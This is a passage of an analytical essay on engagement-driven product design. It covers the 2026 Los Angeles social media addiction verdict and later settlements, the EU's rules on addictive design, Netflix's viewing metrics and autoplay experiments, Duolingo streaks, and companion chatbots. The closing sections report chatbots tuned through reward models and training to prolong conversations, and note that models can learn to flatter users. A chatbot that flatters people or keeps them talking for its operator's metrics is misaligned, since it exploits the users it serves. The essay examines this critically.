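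Meta announced in June 2025 that it would show advertisements in WhatsApp's Updates tab, which is separate from private chats. The killings in India and both sets of experiments came before that change. WhatsApp's history doesn't rule out an influence from its owner's revenue model, but it shows that some harms can occur without advertisements on the screen or a system that ranks what people see.

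## Lawsuits and European rules on addictive design

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Instagram and YouTube liable in a case over whether their design had harmed a young woman. The plaintiff, called K.G.M. in court papers and Kaley by her lawyers, was a 20-year-old from Chico, California. She testified that she had started using YouTube at six and was on social media "all day long" as a child. She joined Instagram, which has a minimum age of 13, at nine according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, or at 11 according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

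Kaley had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. Thousands of other people had filed similar claims, and hers was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides predict how juries would treat the rest.

### The claims and the verdict

Kaley's lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, which alter a person's face in photographs. They compared the apps to a "digital casino". Kaley said she used to run to the bathroom at school to check how many likes her posts got. She also said she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance, while comparing herself with other people and editing her pictures.

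The jury considered two claims against each company. The negligence claim was that the company had not taken reasonable care in designing or running its platform. The failure-to-warn claim was that it knew the platform was dangerous for minors, or likely to be, and did not adequately warn them. For both claims, Kaley had to show that the company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in her harm. In California, a substantial factor must be more than a remote or trivial contributor, but it need not be the only cause. The companies could therefore still be liable even if an unhappy home had also damaged her mental health.

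Meta relied heavily on the plaintiff's home life, citing medical records that described emotional and physical abuse. It also told the jury that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it was closer to television than to a social network. Its data showed that she had spent an average of about one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief vertical videos, since it launched in 2020. That is a good answer to the complaint about infinite scroll on YouTube, but it does not cover autoplay on the ordinary videos she had watched since she was six.

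After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable on 25 March. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. It then found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta, whose share came to $4.2 million, and the rest to YouTube.

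### Separating design from content

American plaintiffs have a legal reason to focus on design. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects web companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers argued that the companies' decisions about how to build the apps had harmed her, and the court told jurors to ignore the content of anything she had seen. If the lawyers had argued instead that particular posts made her hate her body, the companies could have used Section 230 to have the claim thrown out.

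Meta and Google asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She refused on 9 June. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused Kaley's harms "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", and reached a similar conclusion about YouTube. She also rejected a free-speech argument based on the First Amendment. Insurance Journal summarises her reasoning that Section 230 does not address a company's design choices. At this stage a judge asks whether the evidence could support the jury's decision, which is a much easier test to meet than whether the jury was right.

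The distinction between design and content is easier to draw in law than in an app. An endless feed would not hold people's attention for long if the posts were dull. When Jiménez Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts on Facebook but left its buttons and notifications unchanged, people spent less time there, so content affects how long people stay even when the design is constant. Design also has effects across different kinds of content. Autoplay lengthened sessions in the Netflix experiment, whose participants watched all sorts of programmes, and a notification at two in the morning can wake a child whatever the message is about.

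Some features are easier to separate from content than others. A beauty filter is the company's own software and works without posts from other users. The company chooses to display a count of likes, but other users supply the likes. Ranking is the hardest to separate because its purpose is to choose posts. A complaint that a ranking system showed a girl too many pictures of thin models comes close to a complaint about the pictures. Section 230 therefore gives plaintiffs a reason to focus on features such as autoplay rather than on how the optimisation target affects what people see, although the target may matter just as much.

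### Revenue as evidence, and the internal documents

Neither of Kaley's claims depended on how Meta or YouTube earned money. A company can be negligent even if it makes a loss. Her lawyers cited the companies' revenue to explain why they would have taken risks with children. Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, told the jury he did not object to making money, but "when you're making money off of kids, you have to do it responsibly." His complaint is much narrower than Zuboff's or Wu's, since an advertising company could satisfy it by changing its product.

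The documents that Lanier showed the jury were mostly about young users. One from Meta said that to "win big with teens" the company "must bring them in as tweens". Another reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. The clearest document on time spent is the YouTube presentation that included a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. Rachel Lanier, who also represented Kaley, later took it to the Senate.

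These documents are good evidence of a commercial motive for attracting children and holding their attention. They don't show that anyone wanted children to use the apps compulsively. The memo on 11-year-olds is also evidence that Meta knew it had users that young, because it could hardly have measured how often they returned otherwise. Whether Meta knew that returning was bad for them is a separate question. When Lanier questioned him about the documents, Zuckerberg replied that safety had always been a priority and asked why anyone would keep using an app they didn't enjoy, Michigan Public reports. Kleinberg and colleagues describe inferring enjoyment from use as the basic error of platforms that learn what people want from what they do. Children may return to Instagram often because they enjoy it or because they can't stop.

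A record of a company rejecting a safety change would be more damaging, because it would show that someone had identified a problem and a remedy. The memo about Facebook's 2018 ranking formula, in which Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of engagement, is such a record, but it concerned the spread of bad posts rather than the health of teenagers. In a later trial in Oakland, a lawyer asked Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenage safety, according to Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*. Meta settled the next day, and no jury decided whether Mosseri had avoided the data. If he had, it would suggest that he expected bad news.

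None of these documents could prove causation, because a company's figures describe groups of users and Kaley had to show what had happened to her. The jury had her testimony, her medical history and the evidence of therapists on that question. The documents probably mattered more for punitive damages. Under California law, malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety, so jurors could award punitive damages without believing that the companies meant to hurt children.

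### The dispute over harm to teenagers

Throughout the trial, the companies insisted that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental health problems. Kaley's lawyers responded with her own history. Both positions can be correct. Suppose that in a group of 100 teenagers, heavy use makes five worse by 0.6 standard deviations, makes 15 better by 0.2 and doesn't affect the other 80. The average effect would be zero, but each of the five would still have a fair complaint.

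Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's early history. The company opened its site to American colleges a few at a time from 2004, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares changes in mental health among students who had gained access with changes among those still waiting. Access worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Because access depended on a student's college and not on the student's own choice, the result avoids the problem Odgers raises, that depressed teenagers may use social media more. Experiments on adults also suggest harm. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, although participants knew they had left and may have felt better partly because they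 expected to.

Even an effect as small as 0.085 standard deviations can matter across a large population. If 10 per cent of students are above a threshold for depression and symptoms follow a bell curve, an increase of that size in everyone's symptoms would put about 11.6 per cent above the threshold, or about 16 more students in every thousand.

On the other side, Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, analysed surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents. Digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. The measure of technology use included activities such as television and gaming, so it could conceal a stronger link with one kind of app. A correlation can also understate or overstate an effect. Odgers's studies are more persuasive on this point because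 they follow the same teenagers over time.

The early Facebook study is also hard to apply to Kaley's case, because the site then had no endless ranked feed or autoplaying video. Braghieri and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. Part of Kaley's testimony describes something similar, but such comparisons don't require the features that supposedly kept her scrolling. If they are right, removing those features might reduce the time teenagers spend on social media but leave much of the harm.

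None of these studies changed infinite scroll, autoplay or notifications while keeping the rest of a network the same, so none directly tests the claim the jury accepted. The verdict is no substitute for such a test, because jurors in a civil case decide whether a claim is more likely than not to be true for one plaintiff. Ten of the 12 jurors in this case thought it was.

### Appeals and settlements

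Meta filed a notice of appeal in early July. Google said it also planned to appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Meta argues that the case was an attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment. If the appeals court agrees that design can't be separated from content, Kaley could lose her award without any court deciding that Instagram is safe.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state had accused the company of misleading consumers about safety and failing to protect young users from sexual predators on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said it would appeal against that verdict too. The case depended largely on what Meta had told the public and on dangerous contact between users. It is weaker evidence about compulsive use than the Los Angeles verdict, because even an app that children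 rarely opened could expose them to predators.

Most of the cases since then have ended without a verdict. A second bellwether trial, planned for July, never began because TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled and the plaintiff dropped her claim against Meta. In August, four states began a trial against Meta in Oakland that was due to last until October. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled in less than ten days. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the agreements resolve claims under state consumer-protection laws and the federal law on children's privacy, and impose limits that courts can enforce.

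In its settlement, Meta agreed to restrict teenagers' notifications, like counts and total screen time, and to check ages more strictly. Nearly a third of the settlement money depends on what its competitors do. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports a guaranteed $12 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if YouTube, TikTok and Snap reach similar settlements. According to Meta's own accounting, reported by Fortune (2026), the sums are $12.7 billion and $5.3 billion, and the second depends on TikTok and YouTube each adopting a one-hour daily limit, a night mode and age checks, and paying a matching share.

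Meta would therefore pay more if its rivals accepted the same limits. One explanation is that it expects teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram to open TikTok, much as people in the toxicity experiment moved some of their time to Reddit. It may also simply have wanted to pay less if the other companies refused. The reported terms change the product but not Meta's revenue model. If researchers can follow teenagers before and after the limits take effect, the settlement could provide better evidence about design than the trials have.

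More individual claims settled in the autumn. Two teenagers, Kadence from Mississippi and Shawna from Illinois, were due to have their cases heard together in Los Angeles. TikTok and YouTube settled with them first, Meta followed at the end of October, and Snap settled on 2 November, in the week set for opening statements. The terms are confidential. TikTok had separately agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million.

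Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, counts more than 3,000 cases in the California proceeding that included Kaley's and over 3,000 more in a federal one. At $6 million each, the California cases alone would cost $18 billion, though many would presumably fail or be worth far less. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, particularly because a plaintiff can rarely show that one feature caused her harm. He said they are settling even cases they might win to avoid a huge verdict. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University said that bellwethers are a form of statistical sampling. If companies settle these test cases, nobody learns how often plaintiffs would win. Settlements also involve no admission of liability and set no precedent, so they are better evidence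 of how companies expect juries to decide than of how apps affect teenagers.

### European findings against TikTok and Meta

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), regulators can act without an injured plaintiff, because the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks that their services pose. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken this law through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommendation system. It reasoned that constantly rewarding people with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The company already offered screen-time limits, but a researcher quoted in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) said the Commission considered such measures insufficient. A final decision against TikTok could bring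 a fine of up to 6 per cent of its parent company's worldwide turnover.

In July, the Commission found that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks that infinite scroll and autoplay on Facebook and Instagram pose to users' mental health, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). An earlier preliminary finding, in April, concerned children under 13 getting onto both services.

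The Commission can also examine recommendation algorithms, which Kaley's lawyers had to approach carefully. On 6 November it told TikTok to change its main feed because the recommendation algorithm risked exposing children and vulnerable people to harmful content. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) describes the concern as a "rabbit hole effect". TikTok rejected this finding too. Under the DSA, a regulator can treat the videos, the ranking and the endless feed as sources of the same risk, whereas an American court would have to consider whether such a complaint was really about the videos.

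### How the proposed EU laws define addictive design

The Commission has proposed two further laws, neither of which has been passed yet. The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would protect people under 18. The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would update consumer law for people of all ages. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create legal duties.

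| | Digital Services Act | KIDS Act (proposed) | Digital Fairness Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Online platforms, with extra duties for the largest | Social media, video sharing, games, AI companions, general chatbots and app stores | Any business selling to or serving EU consumers |
| Test for addictive design | No separate definition; the largest platforms must assess and reduce risks | Intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors | Designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use |
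| Main duty | Reduce the risk | Do not design or run the service that way for minors | Let users switch the feature off |

The KIDS Act test in the table comes from Article 9, which applies to social media and video-sharing platforms. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists the features that Article 9 identifies, including autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, rewards for posting, and schemes in which users lose benefits unless they return regularly. Protections against these features would apply unless the company had established that a user was over 18.

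Under either proposal, a regulator could act without diagnosing anyone, and without proving that a company intended to create compulsive use, because it is enough for such use to be "likely" or "reasonably foreseen". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects to this. In its statement (ITIF, 2026), Patrick Grady argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that a test based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television. He has a point about "excessive", which doesn't distinguish a gripping novel from a feed that someone wishes they could close. Allcott and colleagues' distinction would help, because it identifies addictive features as those that people would choose in advance to restrict. But the lack of a clinical diagnosis does not show that compulsive use is harmless.

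Neither test mentions advertising. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has blamed business models that treat children's attention as a commodity, but a regulator applying either test would look at what the product does. The Digital Fairness Act covers any trader targeting EU consumers, as Stanciuc explains in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Its general ban on manipulative interfaces applies whatever the business model, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

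The Act would also make clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", which consumer law protects. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this as a clarification of existing law. A company could otherwise argue that someone who scrolls for another hour on a free app has bought nothing and so has made no commercial decision. Under the Act, the extra hour would count whether the service is free or paid.

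The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticises that decision on behalf of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. She notes that 58 per cent of respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. She also fears that companies will make turning the features off as tiresome as dealing with cookie banners, until public annoyance becomes an argument for weakening the law.

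Existing experiments suggest that an off switch would help some people. Some of the Netflix viewers planned to leave autoplay off, and most people used a time-limit tool when Allcott and colleagues offered it to them. But in both studies, researchers recruited volunteers and presented the choice to them directly. Netflix already has an autoplay setting, so the new law might require little more than making that setting easier to find.

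The Digital Fairness Act would therefore apply to Netflix, but the KIDS Act's rules on addictive design probably would not. Netflix chooses its own catalogue instead of hosting videos that users upload, so it isn't a video-sharing platform. A 14-year-old could get protection from autoplay on YouTube but only an option to turn it off on Netflix. A video-sharing site funded entirely by subscriptions would still fall under the stricter rule, so the difference doesn't depend on advertising. The Digital Fairness Act's rules for subscriptions concern payment. Companies could not turn free trials into paid plans without the customer's active acceptance, and customers could cancel online in a few clicks.

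Both proposals cover chatbots. The KIDS Act names AI companions and general conversational chatbots, and puts the authorities that supervise the EU's AI Act in charge of enforcement. The Digital Fairness Act lists certain AI interactions among the features that can encourage compulsive use. American families have brought similar design claims against chatbot companies. These claims avoid part of the problem Section 230 created for Kaley's lawyers, because the company's own model writes the replies.

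A chatbot company can easily let people turn off a daily streak or a message asking them to come back. But if a model has learned in training to flatter people or prolong conversations, there may be no separate feature to turn off, and the company might have to change the training signal. The European Parliament has come closer to regulating the optimisation target itself. In *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*, its members call for a ban on engagement-based recommendation systems for minors. The ban would apply to a feed whether its owner sold advertisements or subscriptions.

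## Netflix and what a subscription service optimises

Netflix sold no advertising until November 2022, so before then an extra hour of viewing brought in no extra money. It still closely tracked how many hours its members watched, which means that selling attention to advertisers can't be the only reason companies want it.

### How Netflix judged a change

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), both Netflix employees at the time, explained the company's reasoning in *The Netflix Recommender System*. All its revenue came from monthly fees and members could cancel easily, so they considered raising revenue through product improvements "fairly equivalent" to giving members more value. Revenue depended on how many people joined, cancelled and later came back. Experiments on members can't measure the word of mouth that brings in new ones, so Netflix's main goal was retention.

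Retention was hard to measure. Only a few per cent of members left each month, many because a payment had failed, and it took a very good improvement to change retention by even 0.1 percentage points. If a share p of members stays and each group in a test has n people, a difference between two groups is statistically significant when it exceeds

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

Detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points in retention takes about 2 million people in each group when half the members stay, and about 150,000 when 98 per cent stay. But Netflix usually tested five to ten versions at once and preferred to use new members, who had not got used to an older version. It had far fewer new members than existing ones, and new members rarely cancelled before their free first month ended.

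The company therefore used viewing time as a proxy for retention, having found that improvements in the two were "strongly correlated". Engineers first tested a new algorithm on past data to see whether it would have ranked highly the videos people went on to play. If it did well, they ran an A/B test for two to six months and compared use of the changed part of the product, total viewing and cancellations. A clear success improved all three. More often, total viewing rose but retention did not detectably change. More often still, people used the new feature more but watched no more overall.

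In some of Netflix's tests, retention rose but viewing did not. Staff suspected chance and repeated these tests, and the improvement usually disappeared. Repeating them was statistically sensible, but it meant that a change that pleased people without making them watch more had to raise retention in two tests.

When Netflix mainly sent DVDs by post, its recommendation system predicted how many stars a person would give a film. Streaming gave the company detailed records of what people watched, and it came to rely on those instead. Social networks have also moved from people's stated opinions towards their behaviour, but Netflix did so when it had no advertisers.

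Gomez-Uribe and Hunt knew that hours were a flawed measure. One good recommendation might lead to a two-hour film or a 60-hour series, so counting hours gave long series far too much credit. Netflix has since refined its proxies. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that predictions from 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as waiting 63 days about 95 per cent of the time. But the predictions caught only 65 to 79 per cent of the changes that had a clear benefit at 63 days. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a newer proxy that combines several measures, which Netflix built from past experiments. The researchers used 123 of those experiments to compare it with the old proxy, and Netflix had computed it for 257 tests by the time they wrote.

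*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports that about two months of improvements to recommendations increased the number of days on which members played something by 0.21 per cent, or less than half a day a year for someone who watches on 200 days. Small gains like this add up, and *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that engagement would fall by 12 per cent if Netflix replaced its current system with one based on popularity.

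### When another hour is worth money

Suppose a service charges $15 a month, and people who watch more are less likely to leave. If the chance of leaving each month is c, a member stays for 1/c months on average. The last column of the table shows what a free service would earn from the same people if advertising brought in 20 cents for each hour they watched.

| Hours watched a month | Chance of leaving each month | Average stay | Total from fees | Total from advertising |
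|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10 months | $150 | $20 |
| 20 | 5% | 20 months | $300 | $80 |
| 40 | 2% | 50 months | $750 | $400 |
| 60 | 2% | 50 months | $750 | $600 |

The subscription service charges a flat fee, but it earns twice as much from someone who watches 20 hours a month as from someone who watches 10, because the heavier viewer stays subscribed longer. Viewing beyond 40 hours earns it nothing more, because the people who still leave do so for other reasons, such as a failed payment. The extra hours also cost it a little to deliver, and the cost of extra use matters much more to companies running chatbots. The advertising service, by contrast, earns another $200 when someone goes from 40 hours to 60.

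A flat fee therefore weakens the incentive to hold attention without removing it, and a company that judges changes by total hours can lose even that benefit. If one change takes 1,000 people from 10 hours to 20, and another takes 1,000 people from 40 to 60, the second adds twice as many hours, but only the first brings in more fees. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe comparing the median or another percentile of viewing between groups. A median would reduce this problem because it doesn't move when people who already watch a lot watch more.

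The table also treats the fee as fixed, but over several years a company may be able to charge more for a service that people use more. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Netflix co-CEO Greg Peters About Engagement and Warner Bros*, the interviewer suggested that slow growth in viewing might limit Netflix's price rises. Peters said the company does treat revenue relative to viewing as a sign of how much more it could earn. Extra hours support a higher fee only if members think those hours are worth paying for, as in economic models of willingness to pay.

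Netflix can also keep people subscribed without taking up much of their time. Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) said the company expected live programmes to take just over 5 per cent of its content spending in 2026 and provide about 1 per cent of viewing hours. Yet live events accounted for six of its ten best days for new sign-ups in the previous five years. Peters told Stratechery that the company wants each audience to have a live event to look forward to about once a month, and Netflix also bills subscribers monthly. Live events suit advertisers too, so subscription fees may not be the only reason for this strategy.

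### Turning autoplay off

Netflix had autoplay by 2016, well before it sold advertising, and began letting members turn it off in 2020. Autoplay fits the company's use of viewing as a proxy for how much members value the service, because it can add hours of viewing whether or not members value the service more.

The participants in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. The researchers then had half of them turn it off. A browser extension checked that they kept to the setting, which also applied on other devices, including the televisions that 92 per cent of participants used. The viewing records came from Netflix, which must give people their data if they ask. To see how much viewing normally varied, the researchers divided the previous six months into overlapping periods, each as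 long as the experiment.

People without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day than the control group and had shorter sessions. The researchers calculated a 1.3 per cent probability of such a large difference in session length arising by chance. The average gap between videos grew by only 24 seconds, so the delay itself saved almost no time. The pause seems to have mattered because it made people decide whether to continue. One participant wrote, "It made me more conscientious of how many episodes I was watching". Another wanted autoplay back to avoid leaving a comfortable bed to find the remote.

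The records show what Netflix played, which participants did not always watch. Several used it to fall asleep, and others had it on in the background while they played games or crocheted. Autoplay can keep playing episodes after a viewer falls asleep, so the 21 minutes may include time when nobody was watching. The experiment was also much too small and short to show whether autoplay prevents cancellations.

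### Whether longer viewing was a harm

Before the experiment, 95 per cent of participants said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84 per cent thought they watched a reasonable amount. But 62 per cent were reluctant to have content play automatically, although all of them had autoplay on. Autoplay is on by default, and some may not have known they could turn it off. For *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus* (2023), Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues interviewed 20 regular users and found that Netflix's features encouraged them to watch more than they had planned. Many of them watched Netflix to improve their mood, and a longer session might have helped with that or left them short of sleep.

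After going without autoplay, the 38 participants decided whether to turn it back on without knowing how their viewing had changed, and some preferred what they were used to. A third of them, about a dozen people, meant to leave it off. Under Allcott and colleagues' distinction between addictive and engaging features, autoplay was addictive for that third and a convenience for most of the rest.

If the effect lasted, 21 minutes a day would come to about 128 hours a year. Whether that is a loss depends on what people would have done instead, and the researchers did not measure sleep, mood or regret. Their results make it plausible that a minority of viewers are modestly worse off, but don't show damage to anyone's health.

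### After the advertising tier

Netflix began selling a cheaper plan with advertisements in November 2022. When a member on that plan goes from watching 40 hours to 60, Netflix earns more money, as the advertising service in the table does. Netflix (2025) told shareholders that it earns money from engagement "through both subscription and advertising revenue".

Advertising still provides a small share of Netflix's revenue. In October 2026, the company expected about $2.7 billion from advertising that year, roughly 5 per cent of its expected total revenue of $51.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Netflix Q3 net profit rises nearly 44 pct* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that members watched more than 97 billion hours in the first half of the year. If they watch as much in the second half, advertising will bring in about 1.4 cents for each hour viewed, against about 25 cents from everything else,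 mostly fees. Advertising revenue per hour must be higher for members who see advertisements, because the average includes those who pay to avoid them.

Peters says advertising did not cause Netflix's interest in engagement. He told Stratechery that the company had been trying for well over a decade to work out which hours matter most to members, and that advertising mainly led it to count individual viewers as well as households. An executive would probably say this, but the 2015 article supports him, since it already discusses the problem of treating all hours alike.

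Netflix now tells investors to pay less attention to hours watched. In its July 2026 letter, quoted in Thurrott's *Netflix Revenues Jump 13 Percent But Warning Signs Emerge* (2026), Netflix defines engagement to include the quality and variety of what it offers, and says it will report viewing once a year instead of twice. Viewing had grown by only 2 per cent, which gave Netflix a reason to prefer other measures. It will not reveal how it measures quality, according to Dolphin Research (2026), so outsiders can't check whether advertising has changed what its teams try to increase.

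Retention and viewing hours can move somewhat separately. EconoTimes' *Netflix Says Member Churn Improved Year Over Year in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that a smaller share of members cancelled in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, even as investors worried about slow growth in viewing. Netflix still wants more viewing. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) expected its short-video deals with publishers, which started in August, to help it catch up with YouTube. Short videos could give Netflix more advertising time to sell, but they could also keep members from leaving, so the company might have wanted them even if it sold no advertising.

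### Duolingo's streaks

The language-learning app Duolingo earns most of its money from subscriptions, but it also shows advertisements to free users, so it is a less clear test than Netflix before 2022. Its best-known feature is the streak, the number of consecutive days someone has completed a lesson. Five minutes a day is enough to maintain one, so streaks encourage people to return often, whereas autoplay encourages them to stay longer.

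Duolingo explains on its blog that the streak feature draws on "loss aversion", people's particular dislike of losing something they have. The longer the streak, the less willing they are to break it. A new animation celebrating each extra day made new learners 1.7 per cent more likely to be using the app a week later. Letting people hold two "Streak Freezes", each of which protects a streak for one missed day, raised the number of daily users by 0.38 per cent.

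The company has run more than 600 experiments on streaks, according to an interview with its retention product manager in Lenny's Newsletter. In one, changing a button's text from "continue" to "commit to my goal" significantly increased retention. The interview also includes a warning that streaks can't make up for a weak product.

All these tests measured use of the app rather than knowledge of a language. Duolingo reports that people who reach a seven-day streak are 3.6 times more likely to finish their course, but keen learners would probably do both anyway. Streaks may still help in a way that autoplay doesn't, because someone who downloads Duolingo to learn Spanish may welcome pressure to practise, while few people join Netflix wanting pressure to watch another episode. Duolingo could find out whether the pressure works by giving streaks to a random half of new learners and testing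 everyone's Spanish a few months later.

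## Companion chatbots sold by subscription

Companion chatbots offer a friend, a partner or a fictional character to talk to, so their subscribers pay for something close to a relationship. A company selling these chatbots therefore has a commercial reason to make customers attached to them, even if it shows no advertisements.

### What the paid plans offer

Replika gives each user a single companion. The free version includes text conversations but offers only friendship. According to AI Tools Atlas, a software directory, the Pro plan costs about $20 a month or $70 a year and adds romantic partners and spouses, voice and video calls, and intimate role play. AppGoblin's *Replika* estimates that the Android app earns all its revenue from in-app purchases, including subscriptions, and none from advertising. Replika's owner, Luka, has repositioned it this year as a wellness product, and its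 chief executive promises on Replika's website to help people "flourish in real life". AI Tools Atlas listed the romantic modes among the paid features as recently as March.

Character.AI lets people talk to millions of characters that other users have written. Its $9.99 monthly subscription buys faster replies and voice calls. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that in July 2025 the company was earning $30 million a year, mainly from subscriptions, with about 20 million monthly users, or $1.50 a year per user. The company also sells advertisements in its social feed and has added banners to its website, but nobody has published how much revenue comes from advertising and how much from subscriptions. This summer it launched interactive drama series whose first eight episodes are free and whose last two require a subscription, according to FoxData's *Character.AI Enters AI Microdrama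 Market* (2026).

Chai, which also hosts user-made characters, sells premium plans and advertising but does not publish how much of its revenue comes from each. Chai (2026) reported annualised revenue of $58 million at the end of 2025, and by July 2026 the company put it at $100 million.

Long conversations with subscribers add to a company's computing costs. However, Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* describes Character.AI as turning its heaviest free users into subscribers, which gives the company a reason to want free users to have long conversations.

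### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

Chai's researchers have been unusually open about their training signal. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues set out to build a chatbot that people would talk to for longer and return to more often. They began with GPT-J, a small open language model, fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made the chatbot bland.

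The researchers used people's behaviour on the app, rather than paid raters, to label which replies were engaging, drawing on 50 million partial conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging only if the user sent another message. Another version counted a reply as bad if the user pressed the button to get a different one. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these labels.

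Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed only the one with the highest score from the reward model, a method called best-of-N sampling. The scores were not used to retrain the chatbot. Drafting 16 replies instead of four made conversations about 14 per cent longer but quadrupled the cost of generating replies. An extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3 per cent.

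Small improvements in each reply can add up to much longer conversations. If the chance that a user sends another message is always p, the average conversation contains

1 / (1 − p)

messages from the user. Raising p from 95 to 96 per cent takes the average from 20 messages to 25. Real users vary much more than this, but the formula shows why a modest reward model could have a large effect. Irvine and colleagues report increases in average conversation length of up to 70 per cent.

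In one 30-day experiment, new users talked to the same underlying chatbot with one of three reward models or with none. The table shows the change for each reward model compared with using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
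| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. People may keep typing because a reply is irritating or unfinished, whereas asking for a different reply is a fairly direct complaint. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) describes a similar pattern among users of Zo, an older chatbot. Users who had very long sessions returned for fewer sessions, although this was only a correlation.

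A subscription company would choose the combined reward in the last row because it keeps the most customers. An advertising company might well choose it too, because it also appears to produce the most chatting. Multiplying the gains in length and retention gives a crude estimate of total chatting, which is about 52 per cent higher with the combined reward than with no reward model, compared with 39 per cent for the first reward and 29 per cent for the second. On these figures, changing the revenue model would not have changed the training signal. The researchers assumed that users who talk for longer and come back are enjoying themselves, and did not measure whether any of the extra conversation was good for them.

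### Engagement training since 2023

Chai still presents engagement as the purpose of its training. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper from the company, compares chatbots by average time spent per visiting user. In a June 2025 press release, Chai credited newer training methods with more engaging conversations and higher 30-day retention, and boasted that its users spent almost three times as long in the app as ChatGPT's did. The company now also uses reinforcement learning, which alters the model instead of only choosing among its drafts. It has not said which user behaviour, if any, supplies the reward.

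The fullest recent account of optimising companion chatbots for engagement comes from Meta, which makes its money from advertising. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed with the stated goal of increasing engagement. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gain was a 19.4 per cent rise in use among people who used the characters at all.

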